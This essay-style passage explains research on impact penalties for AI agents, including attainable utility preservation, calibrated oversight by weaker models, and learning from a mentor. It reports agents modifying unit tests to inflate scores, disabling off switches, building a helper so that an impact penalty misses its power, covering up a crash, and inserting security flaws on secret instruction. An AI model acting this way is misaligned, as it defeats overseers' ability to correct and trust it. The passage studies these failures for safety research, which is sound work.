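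One response is to keep counting goals but give more weight to those that training is likely to find. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks tend to learn simple functions, so we might expect training to favour simple goals. A spike at the worst state would then be unlikely if it took a long program to describe. But they add that we can make any particular function as likely or unlikely as we like by changing the reference machine, a choice that also caused difficulty for orthogonal value. To get a probability of catastrophe, we would need to know which kinds of simplicity real training methods favour.

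Another response is that developers test a network on ordinary cases, whereas a capable agent looks for the outcome with the highest score. If a cat detector classifies 99.9% of pictures correctly, its mistakes hardly matter unless someone goes looking for them. But an agent that searches a billion pictures for the one the detector rates most highly may well find a mistake. Even if Belrose and Pope are right that training usually produces goals close to the intended ones, a sufficiently powerful optimiser of those goals could still cause a disaster. How likely this is depends on how large the remaining errors are and how hard the agent searches, and we can't learn either by counting goals.

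The theory papers of 2025 and 2026 add little direct evidence about this. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* mentions recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, which are small checks on whether code works, to improve their benchmark scores. But it says that most known cases of agents scoring well in ways their developers didn't intend are benign, and that developers can usually correct an objective once they have identified a particular problem. It also leaves open whether a system still pursues an objective after training. Developers often stop training early and then keep the network's settings fixed, and the paper calls for research into when such systems are safe.

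## Can an agent avoid catastrophe while knowing little about human values?

Developers who can't be sure which goal an agent has learned could still try to limit what it does to achieve that goal. Turner's conjecture suggests limiting how much power it gains. If unaligned goals lead to catastrophe mainly because power helps to achieve them, an agent that loses reward for gaining power should have much less reason to cause a catastrophe, even if its designers never tell it what people value.

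Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had already proposed a method of this kind, called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). They wanted designers to be able to correct an agent later if they had given it the wrong goal. Designers can redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but they can't undo an injury to a worker.

### How the penalty works

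The designer first chooses some auxiliary goals, each of which is a reward function. These don't have to include the right goal or even resemble it. For each auxiliary goal, the agent then estimates its attainable utility, the most it could expect to achieve, if it took a particular action now and pursued that goal from then on. It makes the same estimate for doing nothing now. The penalty is the sum of the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

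penalty = the sum, over every auxiliary goal i, of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the attainable utility for goal i. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of all the Qᵢ(nothing), so that doubling every auxiliary reward makes no difference, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward:

AUP reward = reward − λ × penalty / (the sum of Qᵢ(nothing))

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

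In the tea robot example, the room is three squares by two, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot has three auxiliary goals. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for every step at which its condition holds.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step into the vase | Step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vase broken | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Robot on its starting square | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 12 | 1.9 |
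| Penalty divided by 29 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

Two of the goals are opposites, but they don't cancel out, because breaking the vase makes one permanently unachievable and achieves the other only one step sooner.

The robot pays a penalty at each step. With later penalties discounted, the total is about 0.46 for the straight route and 0.23 for the route around the vase. The reward for delivering the tea is worth 9 by the straight route and 7.29 by the route around. If the penalty's weight, λ, is below about 7.4, the robot goes straight and breaks the vase. Between 7.4 and about 32 it goes around, and above that it stays where it is.

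AUP penalises gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone, like the one in relative reachability, wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch.

Even with absolute differences, the penalty can miss most of an effect that takes time. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be permanently shut off unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, although the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have reduced its attainable utility by 250. The solution, as with the vase on the moving belt, is to compare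 the effects several steps later.

### From small grids to SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds. Each one gave the agent an opportunity to cause a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay stuck
- bumping into a person
- disabling the off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
- stopping a pallet before it reached a person

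The agents received no direct reward or penalty for these effects. In the off-switch world, an agent could complete its task only by disabling the switch, so it passed the test by leaving the task unfinished.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
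| AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

The experiments normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but in the crate environment five were enough for a simpler version of AUP that learned by trial and error. Turner and colleagues take this result as evidence that the attainable utilities of different goals are related, so preserving an agent's ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to achieve the right one too. If they were unrelated, designers would probably have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

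AUP's advantage over relative reachability is less impressive than the table suggests. The AUP paper predicts that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support the use of random goals instead of reachable states.

Attainable utilities are also very easy to calculate in a grid with a few dozen states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much it disturbed patterns of green cells, which did not affect its reward.

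This time there was only one auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen it to relate to green cells. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
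| Create cells, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A simpler penalty for any change from the starting state protected green cells better than AUP did in the tasks where little moved by itself. In the last task, where new cells kept appearing, the agent with that penalty wandered around and usually earned nothing.

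The researchers couldn't fully explain why AUP worked as well as it did. Adding auxiliary goals had helped in the small grids, but in SafeLife, agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. When they increased the penalty's final strength beyond 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving. The researchers tested agents in the same environments used for training, except in a separate set of runs on the easiest task, where every episode could use a new environment.

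These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They show that an agent can avoid some damage that nobody described to it. They don't show that the method would restrain an agent capable of taking over a country. The off-switch test comes closest to that problem, and in that test AUP needed a perfect model of what would happen next.

### How strong should the penalty be?

We could calculate the safe range for the tea robot only because we knew all its plans. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, asked how a designer could find a safe strength without knowing them. The agent in his analysis chooses the plan with the highest

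utility − impact / R

R is an allowance for impact, and equals 1/λ. A very small R makes the agent choose a plan with as little impact as possible, which usually means doing nothing. A very large one makes it pursue its goal with hardly any restraint. If one plan offers more utility than another but also has more impact, the agent prefers it once

R > (extra impact) / (extra utility)

Suppose utility is always between 0 and 1, reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. A catastrophe can't beat doing nothing until R reaches 10, because it adds at most 1 to utility and at least 10 to impact. If the best reasonable plan is worth at least 0.3 more than the worst, the agent will choose a reasonable plan by the time R reaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The designer can therefore start with a small R and increase it gradually. After the agent becomes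 useful, R would have to triple before the agent could choose a catastrophe.

In general, R has to grow by a factor of at least 1 + α if

(smallest catastrophic impact) / (largest reasonable impact) ≥ (1 + α) / (utility range of reasonable plans)

In the example, 10 equals 3/0.3, so α is 2. It's enough for the designer to have a lower limit for the ratio of impacts and an estimate of what reasonable plans can achieve. The designer doesn't need to list the plans or know how much the agent's goal overrates the catastrophic ones.

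Donald Hobson objected in a comment that an agent might find a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so he preferred a fixed limit on impact to an exchange rate. TurnTrout replied that the theorem limits utility to 1. This answers the objection, but the design then depends on that limit.

The ratio alone isn't enough to choose a starting value for R, because even an R of 1 might be far too high, depending on the units of impact. If the designer also has a cautious estimate of how much impact reasonable plans have, they can use the theorem to choose a starting value, which would be about 3.3 in the example. TurnTrout also suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and increasing R by that amount each time.

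The whole method depends on the ratio being right. Consider an agent with four plans:

| Plan | Utility | True impact | Impact according to a faulty measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good plan | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | 1.2 |

With the true figures, the agent does nothing until R reaches 1.25, then chooses the modest plan. It switches to the good plan at about 1.67 and to the catastrophe only at 30. With the faulty figures, the catastrophe beats doing nothing at 1.2, before either reasonable plan does. The catastrophe is therefore the first plan the agent carries out, however slowly R increases, and no value of R would make this agent both useful and safe.

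Justifying the ratio also requires some knowledge of human values. To claim that every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of a reasonable plan, the designer needs some idea of which events are catastrophes and which plans are reasonable. This takes much less than a full account of human values, since the designer doesn't have to rank the catastrophes or know how bad they could get. But TurnTrout acknowledges that any argument for a particular ratio will be informal.

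### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

A designer who can't estimate the ratio beforehand could adjust the penalty in response to the agent's mistakes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) propose such a system for agents built on large language models. It keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models or any other programs that score actions.

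At each step, the main agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing, and scores each one for usefulness. Each overseer also scores every action. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. The system then chooses the action with the highest usefulness − λ × penalty.

If a bold action scores 0.83 for usefulness and has a penalty of 2, and the default scores 0.25, the system chooses the default once λ, the weight on the penalty, is at least 0.29.

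The designer also chooses a target, α, for how often the system may do something unacceptable. After each action, the system updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was unacceptable and 0 if it wasn't, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and a target of 5%, each failure raises λ by 0.285 and each success lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so λ stays level if one action in 20 fails.

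Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting strength and λ̄ is a strength at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the limit in this example is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It does require the default to have no loss and every other action to receive some penalty. If all the overseers gave a harmful action exactly the same scores as the default, no value of λ would rule it out.

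One experiment used 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, a standard test for coding agents. For each problem, an agent based on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it with four random files from the same project. The researchers didn't tell the overseers what kinds of flaw might appear. The default was the solution written with the least effort.

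| Target | Flawed solutions chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but with a target of 5% it solved only about half as many problems as the agent without oversight.

The other main experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which players can often gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, an agent with a target violation rate of 10% committed violations in 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% for an agent without a penalty. With a target of 15%, the agent earned about as much reward as the one without a penalty.

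Someone had to decide which actions counted as failures in these tests, though this didn't require a complete account of human values. In the coding test, the researchers knew which solutions they had asked the agent to sabotage. In the games, a language model checked for violations using the benchmark's 13 categories, and the overseers were told to consider matters such as honesty and fairness. What to avoid is therefore defined by the loss and, in the games, partly by the overseers' instructions.

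The system also learns from failures, and nobody could raise λ after human extinction, so it can't be the main protection against extinction. A 5% average would also be a strange target for such an event. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### An agent that builds a helper

A different weakness of AUP is that it measures what the agent itself could achieve. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that the agent could avoid AUP's penalty by building a second machine. His *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* uses a small world where the auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, so the agent's attainable utility depends on how quickly it can get there.

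Suppose the agent is five steps from the button. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each step on the button, its attainable utility is about 6.6. It then builds a powerful helper that pursues the agent's main goal. If the helper could carry the agent to the button in one step, the agent's attainable utility would rise to 10 and it would be penalized. But if the helper is certain to hold the agent back for four steps first, attainable utility stays at 6.6 and the penalty is 0, even though nothing restrains the helper from pursuing the agent's main goal.

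The agent has to decide how the helper will behave, and then build one that behaves that way. If it instead built a helper that would obey any command, the agent's attainable utilities would rise and it would incur the penalty. Armstrong's *Appendix*, on how such a helper could become powerful, adds that the approach also works with the inaction baseline, though less neatly when the world is changing by itself.

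One commenter replied that building a machine to weaken the agent should result in a large penalty, unless the agent could easily undo it. The penalty would be large if the machine made the agent weaker than it would have been after doing nothing. But the machine only needs to cancel out the agent's gains, which leaves the agent's abilities as they were.

Turner suggested using the agent's main goal as the auxiliary goal. The agent might then try to keep its attainable utility for that goal constant while the helper did more and more to achieve it. Turner argued that this is impossible, because whatever the helper achieves counts towards what the agent can expect to attain, and because the penalised reward can't exceed the ordinary reward.

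This penalty seems to answer Armstrong's particular example well, but it gives up the attractive idea that a few random goals could stand in for everyone's interests. It also penalizes an agent for becoming better at its own job, so the designer needs a way to distinguish ordinary progress from dangerous gains in power.

Armstrong thought helpers were only one case of the problem. An agent can gain from any restriction on its own future actions that lowers the measured penalty, and in one of his examples a rock serves the same purpose as the helper. He also suspected that all impact measures fail for the same reason, but said he couldn't explain that reason. His suspicion deserves some weight because he had long experience of building and breaking these measures, but it doesn't identify anything specific for a designer to fix.

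### Neutral, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted more generally that an impact measure could be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful things.

A penalty can fairly easily have any two of three properties: it doesn't depend on human values, it prevents catastrophe, and it leaves the agent useful. If utility never exceeds 1, a penalty of 1.01 for any action is independent of values and keeps the agent from causing a catastrophe, but the agent never acts. A penalty of 0 is independent of values and leaves the agent useful, but it doesn't prevent catastrophe. A designer who could specify human values completely might get safety and usefulness, but the penalty would then depend on those values.

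Shah illustrated the conflict with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. A society might value human superiority at games so highly that it would consider AlphaGo a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values must give AlphaGo the same score in that society as in ours. Permitting the program would fail to protect that society, but forbidding it would deprive us of something harmless, and similar examples would lead the measure to forbid nearly everything else.

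The argument is convincing if "catastrophe" covers whatever any society might consider one. Someone who only wants to rule out objective catastrophes can accept a measure that sometimes allows AlphaGo. Shah therefore also proposed a weaker test. The measure should rule out all routes to human extinction but allow most of what people already used AI for. He doubted that a measure could pass even this test if it also had to work for any values, any goals and any way of describing the world.

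On AXRP, Filan raised a similar problem. If an agent deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city, that should count as a side effect, but it may differ from other changes to the weather only in how much people care about it. Krakovna agreed with Shah that a measure independent of values probably couldn't be useful in the intended way.

Turner replied to Shah that AUP might capture some information about values indirectly. People will probably switch off an agent that does something they hate. An agent that expects to be switched off also expects the action to change what it can attain, so the penalty increases without anyone having to list forbidden actions. But Shah pointed out that this depends on people being able to react. It also doesn't let the agent do something large that people would welcome, such as deflecting an asteroid. And AUP becomes less independent of values as its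 safety depends more on people's approval.

Shah never claimed to have proved that the three requirements conflict. Turner warned him that it is easy to confuse "nobody can do this" with "I don't see how to do this", and said that he had probably spent less than five minutes thinking about how to make AUP less restrictive. Shah then settled for the more modest position that anyone proposing an impact measure should explain why his argument doesn't apply to it. This demand is reasonable, and the experiments don't meet it, because avoiding damage in a few games doesn't show that a measure would rule out every catastrophe.

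Turner later suggested a trade-off of his own, with low confidence. A designer might be able to have any two of the following:

- an agent that can have large effects
- no ready-made description of the world, or *ontology*, in terms of things like people and buildings
- few or no assumptions about human values

He thought AUP might give up large effects, but it could do small amounts of good without being told what people are or what they want. He thought an agent with an ontology might have large good effects and still avoid catastrophe without knowing much about human preferences.

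An ontology already contains some information about what matters. The fan's stirring of the air counted as a larger change than the sleeper's death until someone chose to describe the room in terms of people. Turner's suggestion is therefore more plausible if the "few assumptions" can include that choice. Even then, the agent would need far less than a complete theory of what people want.

### A crash and a cover-up

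Turner made his suggestion in a discussion with Matthew Barnett about how to train an AI to pursue whatever reward function its designers choose. Barnett had argued that this part of AI safety depends on human values, though it seems neutral because aliens with completely different values would face the same problem.

Barnett starts from the fact that an agent will meet situations that didn't occur in training. Its training rewards don't determine what it should do there, so it has to generalize from them. He imagined training a spacecraft to land on pads that have flags around them and all happen to be red. On a later mission, the real pad has flags around it, but someone has painted a distant crater red. "Land on red things" and "land between flags" both fit the training, and the first may even be simpler. We think the second is right because of what we want from a landing pad.

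A commenter suggested that the agent could use the reward function itself instead of only the rewards it received in training. If the designers had written that landing on anything blue scores −10, to protect an astronaut in a blue spacesuit, the agent could check its plans against this rule even if it had never seen anything blue. This would help when the designers had written the right rule, but not with dangers they hadn't thought of, which are the cases that worried Barnett.

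Barnett also needed to say which failures matter most. He borrowed the idea of *unacceptable behaviour* from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Someone training a self-driving car might regard a crash as tragic but acceptable, and a deliberate attempt to cover it up as unacceptable. The crash may do more physical damage, so the size of the effect doesn't determine which behaviour is unacceptable. Barnett couldn't see how to make this distinction consistently without inferring human values.

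Turner replied that people should be more careful about saying that a problem requires information about values, because one definition of the problem might seem to require it while another way of getting the same behaviour doesn't. Building an AI that only does small things shouldn't require a full specification of value, even though it can seem that we have to list every bad thing the AI shouldn't do. He also suggested testing Barnett's reasoning on an easier problem, how to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward signal. If the reasoning implied that this problem depends on human values too, it might prove too much.

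The cover-up partly supports Turner's view, because it prevents the trainer from finding out what went wrong and correcting the car. We can describe that harm as a loss of the trainer's power without saying what the trainer values. But a designer still has to decide that the trainer's power matters more than that of a thief who wants to steal the car. The description also wouldn't distinguish every acceptable failure from every unacceptable one, which is what Barnett wanted. He seems to be right that the complete distinction depends on values, but Turner is right that an agent could avoid many of the worst failures without making that distinction.

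### Asking a mentor

In another discussion, Armstrong argued that human values define which effects are "large" and "dangerous". Shah agreed that a safe AI would need some information about human values but didn't think it would need to know all of them. If an agent faced a choice between two unfamiliar futures, it could explain the options and ask, as a good assistant would.

Benjamin Plaut and several co-authors studied a mathematical version of this approach in 2024. In each round, an agent faces a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The objective is to maximise the product of the payoffs:

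chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where μ₁ is the payoff in the first round and T is the number of rounds.

Most learning methods maximise a sum instead. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent with 999 payoffs of 1 and a single payoff of 0 has a nearly perfect sum, but its product is 0. Small risks also accumulate in the product. A 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance of avoiding it in all of them.

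An agent that learns by trying everything will eventually try something disastrous. Plaut and his co-authors instead have the agent learn from a mentor, and they assume that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones.

In general, an agent must provably keep asking its mentor for help in a substantial share of rounds, or it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern that the agent can learn, advice about old situations may reveal too little about the next one. But if the behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn under standard assumptions if mistakes were harmless, there is a method that also works when mistakes can be catastrophic. As the number of rounds grows, the share in which the agent asks for help approaches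 0, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

In 2025 Plaut and his co-authors extended the approach to environments where the agent's actions affect what happens later, sometimes irreversibly. The agent now tries to earn reward as well as stay safe. They prove that, under similar assumptions, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach 0. The agent doesn't have to make irreversible mistakes to reach this point.

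The agent doesn't need a formula for catastrophe, but the approach still depends on a definition. Plaut's payoffs are a template, and the mentor's behaviour supplies the information that a designer would otherwise have to write down. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor would have only a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the agent can satisfy the guarantee with about the same chance. A general who wants to take over a country could be an excellent mentor for an agent that avoids whatever the general regards as a disaster.

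The assumption about similar situations can fail too. If a mentor tells the tea robot to wash a dirty cup, that advice is probably good for most dirty cups, but not for one that contains evidence of a poisoning. The robot can't tell these cups apart if its description of the kitchen leaves out the poisoning, so it won't ask again. To know when to ask, it needs a description that includes the differences people care about.

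People can also give bad answers. In the discussion between Shah and Armstrong, another commenter worried that AI systems might persuade people of mistaken views about what is valuable, which they might then pass on to their own machines. Plaut's results concern an agent that learns from a mentor's behaviour, and they wouldn't protect a mentor whose judgement the agent had already changed.
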